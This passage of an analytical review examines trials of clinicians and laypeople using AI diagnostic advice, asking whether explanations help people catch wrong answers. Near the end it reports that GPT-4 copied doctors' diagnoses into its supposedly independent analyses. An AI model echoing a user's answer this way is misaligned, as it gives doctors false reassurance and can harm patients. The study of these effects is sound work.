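The lesson beforehand may have made this worse. The researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the ABCDE rule, so its explanation used the same checklist the readers had just learned. The readers knew that asymmetry was a warning sign, but unlike a dermatologist who has seen hundreds of dysplastic moles, they had no experience of how asymmetric a harmless mole can be.

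Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely cited a sign that was absent. More often, they cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. The researchers suggest that naming a feature leads people to reinterpret an ambiguous image, but they didn't test this directly. A direct test would require asking people to rate a mole's symmetry before and after reading the explanation.

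### Whether physicians resisted the wrong advice

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses. Their only list of options was an autocomplete function that covered 445 diseases. Most of the images showed atopic dermatitis (the most common kind of eczema), pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

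Without AI advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. The advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice, and Columbia DBMI calls their expertise a firewall.

But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much further. Laypeople started at about 70%, and wrong advice with an LLM explanation lowered their accuracy by 21 points, or roughly three-tenths. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points. Each kind of explanation went to about 38 physicians, who saw two or three wrong diagnoses each, so a fall of that size would amount to about three decisions, too few for the experiment to have detected.

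The comparison between explained and unexplained advice is just as imprecise. When the AI was wrong, physicians who read an LLM explanation did 2.8 points better than those who saw only the diagnosis, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better, so the result does not rule out substantial harm from the explanations.

Measuring the change in accuracy can miss an AI's influence on a physician who is already wrong. Suppose a patient has cutaneous T-cell lymphoma and a physician first diagnoses ringworm, then switches to psoriasis after the AI wrongly suggests it with a persuasive explanation. The physician was wrong before and after, so the change in accuracy is zero, even though the AI's explanation persuaded them. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

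In an MIT news article by Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the result to clinicians forming their own diagnosis first and using their medical knowledge to test what the AI tells them, which lets them spot a bad explanation. That surely happens when the clinician knows the disease. But the physicians' unaided diagnoses in this task were usually wrong, which suggests that many of them had too little training in these conditions to check the AI reliably.

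Physicians who read LLM explanations had a clearer sense of when they were right. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the LLM's text and so thought harder about it. The finding is encouraging but fragile, because the reported significance level implies that the higher correlation rests on only about 26 data points.

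The physicians' wariness may have limited how much they benefited from correct advice. LLM explanations helped them least of the four kinds of advice, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone. The difference isn't statistically significant, but it could arise if some physicians found grounds in the explanations for rejecting a correct diagnosis.

### Comparing physicians with students

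The laypeople and the physicians did different tasks, so comparing the physicians with the 320 medical students, who diagnosed the same rashes, is a fairer test of expertise. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other differences, physicians were 6.7 points less likely than students to be deferential. Participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less.

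The second result separates task expertise from general training. Knowing about skin made about as much difference as being a physician. Deference did not fall steadily with seniority. Participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than those with one to three years, but for those with more than 20 years the difference was only 3 points, well within chance. Columbia DBMI's statement that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience" overstates these findings.

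The measure does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. It works fairly well in the mole task, because there are only two possible answers and anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong must have agreed with it. In the rash task, a physician can be wrong in hundreds of ways, so a wrong answer need not match the AI's. If physicians who ignored the AI were right 11.5% of the time on these images, between 69% and 78% of them would misdiagnose all two or three images that the AI got wrong. The researchers would label all of those physicians deferential, even though they had ignored the AI.

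The same problem also affects the study's finding that deferential people did worse without AI. Deferential laypeople scored 65.8% without AI and other laypeople scored 72.5%, while the gap among physicians was about 19 points. Zewe reports this as evidence that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may well be true, but people with less skill were always more likely to be labeled deferential.

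The comparison with students still matters for patients because physicians more often reached a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, as did people who knew more about skin. But the study can't show how much of that came from resisting the AI and how much from being better at diagnosis.

### Why competent students lost the most in Wuhan

These results seem to conflict with the Wuhan experiment, in which explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who were competent but unsure of themselves. If knowledge protects readers, those students should have been harmed less than their weaker classmates.

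Starting accuracy may account for much of this, since in both experiments the groups that started out more accurate tended to lose more accuracy. In Wuhan, the competent students started higher than the weaker ones. Xu's physicians were more like the weaker students, despite their training, because so few of them could identify the rashes. The laypeople started higher because their task was easier, with only two possible answers.

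Certainty may also matter separately from knowledge. In Wuhan, competent students who were sure of themselves lost about half as much as those who were unsure. Xu and colleagues did not divide physicians this way, but those who knew more about skin disease were also about 14 points more confident. Some of their apparent resistance could therefore be a confident person's reluctance to change an answer, which helps only when the answer is right.

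The differences between the Wuhan groups could also be due to chance, so there may be no real conflict to explain. Neither experiment tested how clinicians with high task expertise, the readers who matter most here, respond to wrong advice with and without an explanation.

### When the AI answers first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some diagnosed each image alone and then saw the advice. Others saw the advice with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. By the end, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy differed by only half a point for laypeople and two points for physicians. Neither difference was significant.

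The order seemed to affect deference more. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential laypeople by an average of 8.4 points. Among physicians who read LLM explanations, it raised the share by 19 points, the largest increase for any kind of advice. A plausible reason is anchoring. A physician who reads a finished argument for psoriasis before forming an opinion may then look mainly for signs of it.

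The weakness of the deference measure matters less in this comparison, because random assignment should have put equally skilled people in both groups. But there were few physicians. If the 38 or so who read LLM explanations were split evenly, the 19-point difference is about four people. The preprint's supplement reports no significant effect of order on physicians' deference, and the laypeople's increase was not significant either. The physicians' result is better treated as a good reason to run a larger trial than as the clear finding Columbia DBMI presents.

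### Radiologists who saw the advice first

An older experiment separated task expertise from general medical training more cleanly. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

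Task expertise helped, but it did not fully protect radiologists from wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Another 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice, compared with 17% of the other physicians.

Bad advice also had about the same average effect on specialists as on other physicians. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. These figures don't show how many of the mistakes the advice caused, because nobody read the X-rays without advice. Some of the X-rays were hard to read. In two cases with especially large gaps, the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss disease.

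The radiologists were better at recognising bad advice than at resisting it. They marked inaccurate advice down by 1.00 point for quality, compared with 0.40 for the other physicians. They also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. A hospital may therefore learn little about whether its specialists follow an AI's advice by asking whether they trust it.

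More experienced radiologists in this trial were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor any other measured characteristic predicted who would be susceptible to wrong advice. All participants saw the advice before making a diagnosis, which may be one reason expertise protected them less than the claims about Xu's physicians would suggest.

### Trainees deciding on autism referrals

The most dramatic result for inexperienced clinicians comes from a small study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 clinicians and trainees read the notes of four real children and decided whether to refer each for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, they had help from ADIS, software that underlines sentences matching the official diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the matches, and suggests a diagnosis. The underlined sentences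 faithfully explain the suggestion because it follows directly from the count.

| | Still in training | Training complete |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 13 of 20 right (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Software right | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Software wrong | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

When the software was wrong, trainees were wrong every time, while clinicians who had finished their training were right two-thirds of the time. The difference in pattern between the groups was statistically significant. But the trainees' result comes from only four decisions, so one correct answer would have raised their accuracy from 0% to 25%.

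For one of the two children the software got wrong, the researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism. The software suggested the opposite. Both trainees who had the software got this child wrong, while three of the four trainees without it were right. Among the fully trained clinicians, two of the four with the software were right, and the two without it were both wrong. The trainees may have trusted the software over a plain statement in the record, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

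Participants were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. Leroy and colleagues say that AI support can help inexperienced clinicians, but correct suggestions raised trainees' accuracy only from 65% to 69%. They compared participants by whether they had completed their medical training, which does not guarantee skill at recognising autism.

### Who gains from good advice

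There is firmer evidence that correct explanations help people with less task expertise. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians advice that was always correct, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who then did about as well as the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant.

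The gains for specialists and non-specialists differ by only about 2 points, so the trial doesn't firmly show that non-specialists benefit more. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seem to have helped the radiologists considerably too, which suggests that task expertise can vary from case to case within a specialty. A mark on an X-ray is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, because the reader can look at the marked spot to see whether anything is there.

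Specialists can also gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to catching melanomas and clearing harmless lesions. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

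Specialists also face the opposite risk of ignoring advice that would have helped. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI that classified 19 of them correctly. Dermatologists who were initially right kept their answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who were initially wrong switched to the correct answer only 10% of the time when the AI was right.

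The dermatologists' average accuracy rose by only about a point, to 65%, although copying the AI's answers would have given them 79%. Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. Those with up to five years of experience gained no more from it than their more experienced colleagues did.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. Participants answered on a scale from benign to malignant, and answers near the middle counted as wrong, so a dermatologist could move a long way towards the AI's correct answer and still be marked wrong. The AI also gave no reasons, and an explanation might have persuaded more of them. Even so, the dermatologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 82 times.

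## Whether seeing the steps helps clinicians catch wrong advice

The best case for showing clinicians an AI's reasoning comes from a radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues. In the trial, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 answers. They typed their diagnoses instead of picking from a list, and the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers.

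The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of text written by GPT-4. In the last two columns of the table, the two ends of each range are the rates for sound and flawed explanations.

| What radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
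|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on list), 80% (anywhere) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step text | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the steps also scored 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the short output, and 9.7 points higher (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw the differential. The short output sometimes included a reason, so the 7.2-point difference is between a long explanation and a brief one or none.

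Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. According to the news item from LMU Klinikum, short answers and lists without explanation can foster misplaced confidence. If this is right, displayed reasoning protects against false reassurance. The figures on wrong diagnoses test this more directly than the overall gain in accuracy does.

### Whether the radiologists caught more errors

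Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning steps followed 30.4% of its wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the short output followed 25.0% when the accompanying explanation was sound and 30.6% when it was flawed. (An explanation can describe a scan accurately and still support the wrong disease.) The steps therefore gave no visible protection compared with a short answer. Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses with the steps than with a differential (a list of possible diagnoses), so the hospital's warning fits differentials but not short answers.

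These rates come from few decisions. GPT-4 was wrong on four cases in the step-by-step group (92 answers) and five in the short-output group (120 answers). With both kinds of explanation combined, radiologists followed about 28% of the wrong diagnoses in the short output. Even if every answer counts as independent, the difference between the groups could plausibly range from 10 percentage points in favour of the steps to 14 points against them. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the steps prevented errors, though they may have prevented some.

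The measure also counts wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's by coincidence. Spitzer and colleagues do not report how often the unaided group made the same wrong diagnoses, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 30.4% followed the AI rather than making the mistake independently.

Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound. If they had been checking the steps, they might also have hesitated when a step was wrong. Eight of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses came with a flawed explanation, the only split that fits the group sizes and percentages. Spitzer and colleagues note that the correctness of the explanation had a limited effect on adherence.

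The radiologists may still have noticed the flaws. Someone who recognised the eye melanoma could rightly dismiss "Pathological Confirmation" as a slip and keep the diagnosis. But because errors in the steps made so little difference, it is hard to conclude that the steps helped radiologists tell good advice from bad.

Based on the published rates, radiologists who saw the steps gave a correct diagnosis that matched GPT-4's in about 340 of 460 answers (73.9%), compared with about 320 of 480 (66.7%) for those who saw the short output. This gap accounts for roughly the whole 7.2-point advantage, since cases that GPT-4 got wrong contributed about equally to both groups' scores.

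About 4.4 of the 7.2 points came from GPT-4 getting one more case out of 20 right when it wrote out its steps. The other 2.8 came from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often, 92% of the time compared with 89%. So the steps accompanied better answers and may have made good answers more convincing. That would still benefit patients, because GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, who would have done better on average by copying it. But the steps would reduce false reassurance only if they helped radiologists reject wrong advice.

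### Adjusting for the better answers

Spitzer and colleagues knew that GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats and made several adjustments. The table shows how each adjustment affected the comparison between the steps and the short output.

| Analysis | Advantage of the steps over the short output |
|---|---|
| Main result | 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) |
| Adjusted for radiologists' experience and skills | 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9) |
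| Adjusted for decision time and length of text | 2.5 points |
| Adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct | Odds of a correct answer 1.66 times as high (1.10 to 2.49) |
| Only cases where every format was equally right or wrong | 94.0% correct compared with 89.6%, not significant |

Adjusting for experience hardly changes the estimate but makes it less certain. The adjustment for time and length is difficult to interpret because showing the steps necessarily makes an answer longer, so removing the effect of length may remove part of the effect the trial was designed to measure.

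The odds in the fourth row are the best evidence that the steps themselves had some value beyond GPT-4's better answers. However, this analysis also adjusts for errors in the explanations, and the published rates imply that 12 of the 20 step-by-step texts contained a flaw, compared with five of the short ones. The adjusted odds therefore estimate how the steps would have performed if their explanations had been as sound as the short ones.

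The last row is the most direct response to the objection about accuracy, since it drops any case on which the formats differed in correctness. Its percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. Radiologists without AI got 77.6% of these right, and the three groups with AI got between 89.6% and 95.8%, with the differential group highest. Scores that high would be very unlikely if GPT-4 had been wrong on even one of them. The analysis therefore compares formats on easy cases with good advice and can't show whether any format helps a radiologist catch a mistake. Spitzer and colleagues also note that the restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

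Chance could also explain the main result. Each radiologist saw only one format, and with about two dozen in a group, a few unusually skilled people could shift the average by several points. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest trials in which each doctor tries several formats.

The steps also helped radiologists with high task expertise. On cases within their own subspecialty, radiologists scored 13.0 points higher with the steps than without AI, and 7.9 points higher with the short output. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its staff might not have picked the most useful one.

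The step-by-step texts were also short enough to read in about a minute, while a full reasoning trace can be far longer. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI talked to patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. The researchers withheld its traces from the doctors, largely because nobody could have read them in time. They also found that the model's confidence rose over time but was not associated with better diagnostic accuracy. They argue that simply giving doctors the traces is unlikely to improve diagnosis, which is a reasonable prediction, but the study did not test it.

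### A fault that clinicians could see

An earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), gave clinicians an unusually good chance to spot a faulty model. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, usually from smoking).

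The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

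The biased model's heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age but not evidence of pneumonia, so they revealed the actual fault. An LLM's explanation would probably have been less faithful, because an LLM asked to justify "pneumonia" would likely describe the lungs.

| Advice | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
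| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly did not reverse all of it. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have, according to a summary of the trial in The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors.

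Jabbour said in the same article that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. Clinicians may have missed them partly because a heat map shows where a model responded but not why. A clinician who sees colour over the collarbone has to know that a sound model would respond to the lungs, and then treat the colour as a reason to reject the prediction. Many of these clinicians may have had little practice with such maps. A sentence such as "the patient's bones look old, so pneumonia is likely" would be much easier to reject.

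The trial is now old and did not test step-by-step text, but it still shows that a faithful explanation may fail if readers don't know what to do with it. It also separates the effect of biased predictions from the effect of explanations. The biased predictions alone lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, while adding or removing the explanation changed it by about two points at most.

A smaller study had a similar result when the AI's advice was good. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rates the study among the more reliable in its field. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

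### When a bad explanation gives the answer away

A wrong answer may come with visibly poor reasons, which readers can use as a warning. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but mostly weren't radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and each participant decided whether it was definitely, maybe or not present.

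The AI was right on 70% of the X-rays. Each participant saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This let the researchers analyze the correctness of the AI's suggestions separately from that of its explanations.

Four of their examples show why the two need separating:

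- The AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Its explanations were poor, and readers who saw them did better than those who saw only the suggestion.
- It wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs. Its explanations contained mostly correct information, and readers who saw them were more likely to agree with the mistake.
- It correctly suggested aspiration (food or liquid in the airways) but explained it badly, and readers did worse than with no explanation.
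- It correctly suggested pneumonia and explained it well. Readers did very well, especially with text.

The overall results were similar. Explanations helped when good ones accompanied correct answers and poor ones accompanied wrong answers, and they did harm when the two were mismatched. A reader who checks an explanation and finds it accurate will reasonably trust the answer more, so accurate observations supporting a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than inaccurate ones. The meal and the antacid in the reflux example would have this effect.

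On average, the text explanations made participants rely too much on the AI. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format, possibly because the map let readers compare the text with a place on the film. By contrast, the heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues had no text to explain what they showed.

These results imply that the benefit of showing reasoning depends on how often wrong answers come with poor reasons. Kayser and colleagues used a small model trained on sentences from radiology reports, and its explanations varied widely in quality. They also chose the X-rays so that good and bad explanations were about equally common. A current LLM writes fewer obviously bad explanations, which helps when its answer is right but may remove a useful warning when it is wrong.

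The texts were also brief statements of evidence rather than chains of steps. The researchers deliberately recruited people who would need some help, and specialists might spot more of the accurate but misleading explanations. Even so, this trial tests the question much more directly than the radiology trial. Each of the 85 participants received 24 wrong suggestions, which produced about 2,000 decisions on wrong advice.

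Other research has had mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of the studies tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three of the studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong.

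This tally gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial, and it combines heat maps, similar cases and text as explanations. Only three of the 45 studies used LLMs, and only two took place in real clinics. The tally is best treated as a reason to doubt any general claim that explanations help or harm clinicians. Averaging results across right and wrong advice can also hide both the help and the harm, which may partly have happened in the 13 studies.

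### Doctors trained to question AI

If displayed reasoning doesn't reliably expose errors, training clinicians to look for them might help. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, had completed 20 hours of AI training. It covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

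Forty-four doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

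The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Doctors earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against each one, for their final diagnosis, and for suggesting sensible next steps. The reviewers who marked the answers didn't know which group each doctor was in.

Doctors with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in top-diagnosis accuracy was 18.3 points. Only half of the cases contained a planted error, so if the errors lowered scores only on those cases, the loss there was about twice as large.

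A 14-point loss is serious for doctors who had just learned to evaluate AI output. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have lost as much or more. The trial also can't show how the explanations affected the doctors, because the researchers didn't compare flawed recommendations with and without reasons.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue in a reply that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information. A mistaken laboratory report would also worsen a doctor's diagnoses, but that wouldn't mean the doctor was biased towards laboratories. Using a source that is usually right can be sensible even when it is wrong.

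The objection is strong. The registration uses the gap in scores as the measure of automation bias, so any harm from the planted errors would count as bias by definition. Both groups had access to AI. No group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, and none worked without advice. The scoring also makes the gap harder to interpret, because a doctor who worked from the AI's list of findings could lose points for evidence as well as for the diagnosis.

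A lower score doesn't show that a doctor failed to check the AI's advice. The doctor might look up a flawed recommendation, find nothing that clearly contradicts it and accept it. A trial of automation bias therefore needs to record what doctors checked, or at least show that they scrutinise an AI less than they would another equally accurate source.

The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust AI more than it deserves, training or warnings about AI may help, and Qazi and colleagues have since tested a warning. If doctors respond to false information from any source in much the same way, a hospital will probably gain more from making the advice more accurate or easier to verify.

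### Which trial would settle the question

To test for automation bias, researchers could randomly assign doctors to see a wrong suggestion labelled as an AI's, the same suggestion labelled as a colleague's, or no suggestion. If more doctors accepted the mistake from the AI than from an equally reliable colleague, that would be evidence of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 with advice on chest X-rays and found that the label did not affect diagnostic accuracy. Their result supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although doctors' habits may have changed now that many use LLMs routinely.

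A test of displayed reasoning has to vary the reasons while keeping the AI's answer the same. Otherwise, better answers could account for the benefit, as they partly do in the radiology trial. Doctors would first diagnose each patient alone. They would then see the AI's answer, right or wrong, with no reasons, accurate reasons, or reasons containing an error they could find by checking the patient's record. The researchers would count how often doctors adopted the specific wrong diagnosis the AI gave, and would include both specialists and doctors unfamiliar with the condition.

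Such a trial needs many more decisions on wrong advice than most trials have included. To detect a drop from 30% to 20% in how often doctors adopt a wrong diagnosis, it needs about 290 of these decisions in each group, and more once the analysis accounts for each doctor making several of them. The radiology trial had 92 such decisions in its step-by-step group.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose an insulin dose alone, then saw an AI's dose, then the same dose with an explanation. In 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the factors in the explanation and their supposed contributions to the dose without telling the clinicians. This isolates the effect of bad reasons better than changing the whole recommendation would. But the explanation always came last,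 so some clinicians may have changed the dose simply because they had a third chance to consider it.

The table shows what each trial varied. "Both" marks trials whose results let readers compare explained and unexplained advice when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Trial | What varied | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | The explanation, though the accuracy of the answers changed with it | Which kind of GPT-4 output was most useful overall |
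| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | Both | Whether heat maps reduced the harm from a biased model |
| Qazi and colleagues, AI-trained doctors | The correctness of the advice | How much planted errors lowered scores |
| Kayser and colleagues, doctors and students | Both, with separate ratings of the explanations | Whether good or bad reasons changed the response to right and wrong advice |
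| Insulin-dosing study | The explanation | How clinicians responded to faulty reasons for an unchanged dose |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students in Wuhan | Both | How much an explanation added to the effect of right or wrong advice |
| Xu and colleagues, skin conditions | Both | The same, for laypeople and physicians, though with few wrong diagnoses per person |
| Teng and colleagues, medical students | The explanation and the answer it promoted, together | The combined effect of a wrong suggestion and an argument for it |

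## Safeguards in the way clinicians use the advice

Reading an AI's reasons does not reliably protect clinicians from its wrong answers, so researchers and clinics have also tried changing when and how the advice appears. For example, a clinician may have to diagnose the patient before seeing the advice, or may see a warning beside a doubtful answer. Measures that make clinicians more sceptical should lead them to reject more wrong advice, but may also lead them to reject more good advice. Because most advice is good, even a small rise in the share of good advice they reject can cancel the benefit.

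### Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

A doctor who has written down "possible heart attack" before the AI suggests reflux can compare the suggestion with their own assessment. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried a decision-support system, a large proportion preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it.

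Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the order matters. They gave 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 customised with a long prompt. In one group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the AI and saw its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering.

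The other 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as UpToDate and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI gave its own analysis, then a table showing where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, with brief comments on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. These doctors then kept or revised their answers. Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

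| Who answered | Average score | Gain over doctors without AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | | |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) | 11 min 28 s |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | | |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (−1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). If these results are taken at face value, answering first made doctors' decisions slightly worse and added about a minute per case. The added time rose to a minute and a half when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

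This is weak evidence against the safeguard. Answering first is meant to help when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors in its advice, and the AI alone outscored the doctors by 12 points. With advice that good, whichever workflow makes doctors rely on it more will usually produce better scores. In 12 of the 146 cases where doctors answered first, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they saw the AI's analysis, and in 52 it rose. The other group has no comparable figure because those doctors gave no answer before seeing the advice.

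The 6.8-point gain may also slightly overstate the AI's benefit. The 75% score comes from the same 43 doctors' first answers, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at the case. The doctors also knew the AI's analysis was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers.

Answering first may make clinicians less likely to accept correct advice from the AI. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues also answered first, and they rarely gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right. But Xu and colleagues, who tested both orders, found almost no difference in accuracy and only weak signs that seeing the AI's answer first made people more deferential.

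Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI tended to agree with doctors who answered first. Their prompt told GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the doctor had pasted in both at once. In a sample of 29 of these supposedly independent analyses, 14 included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI had seen only the case, 1 of 29 analyses included all three of a doctor's diagnoses. The gap is very large, although the sample covers only two of the six cases.

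If an AI receives the doctor's diagnosis before it analyses a case, its agreement with the doctor could cause false reassurance. A doctor who wrongly suspects reflux and then finds it on the AI's list may count that as a second opinion, even though the AI has partly copied the doctor's own answer. Software can prevent this by having the AI analyse the case first.

### Warnings beside doubtful answers

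A warning can show doctors which answers to check more closely without slowing down every case. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. In the team's earlier trial, training had not been enough to protect doctors from flawed advice. In the new trial, each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

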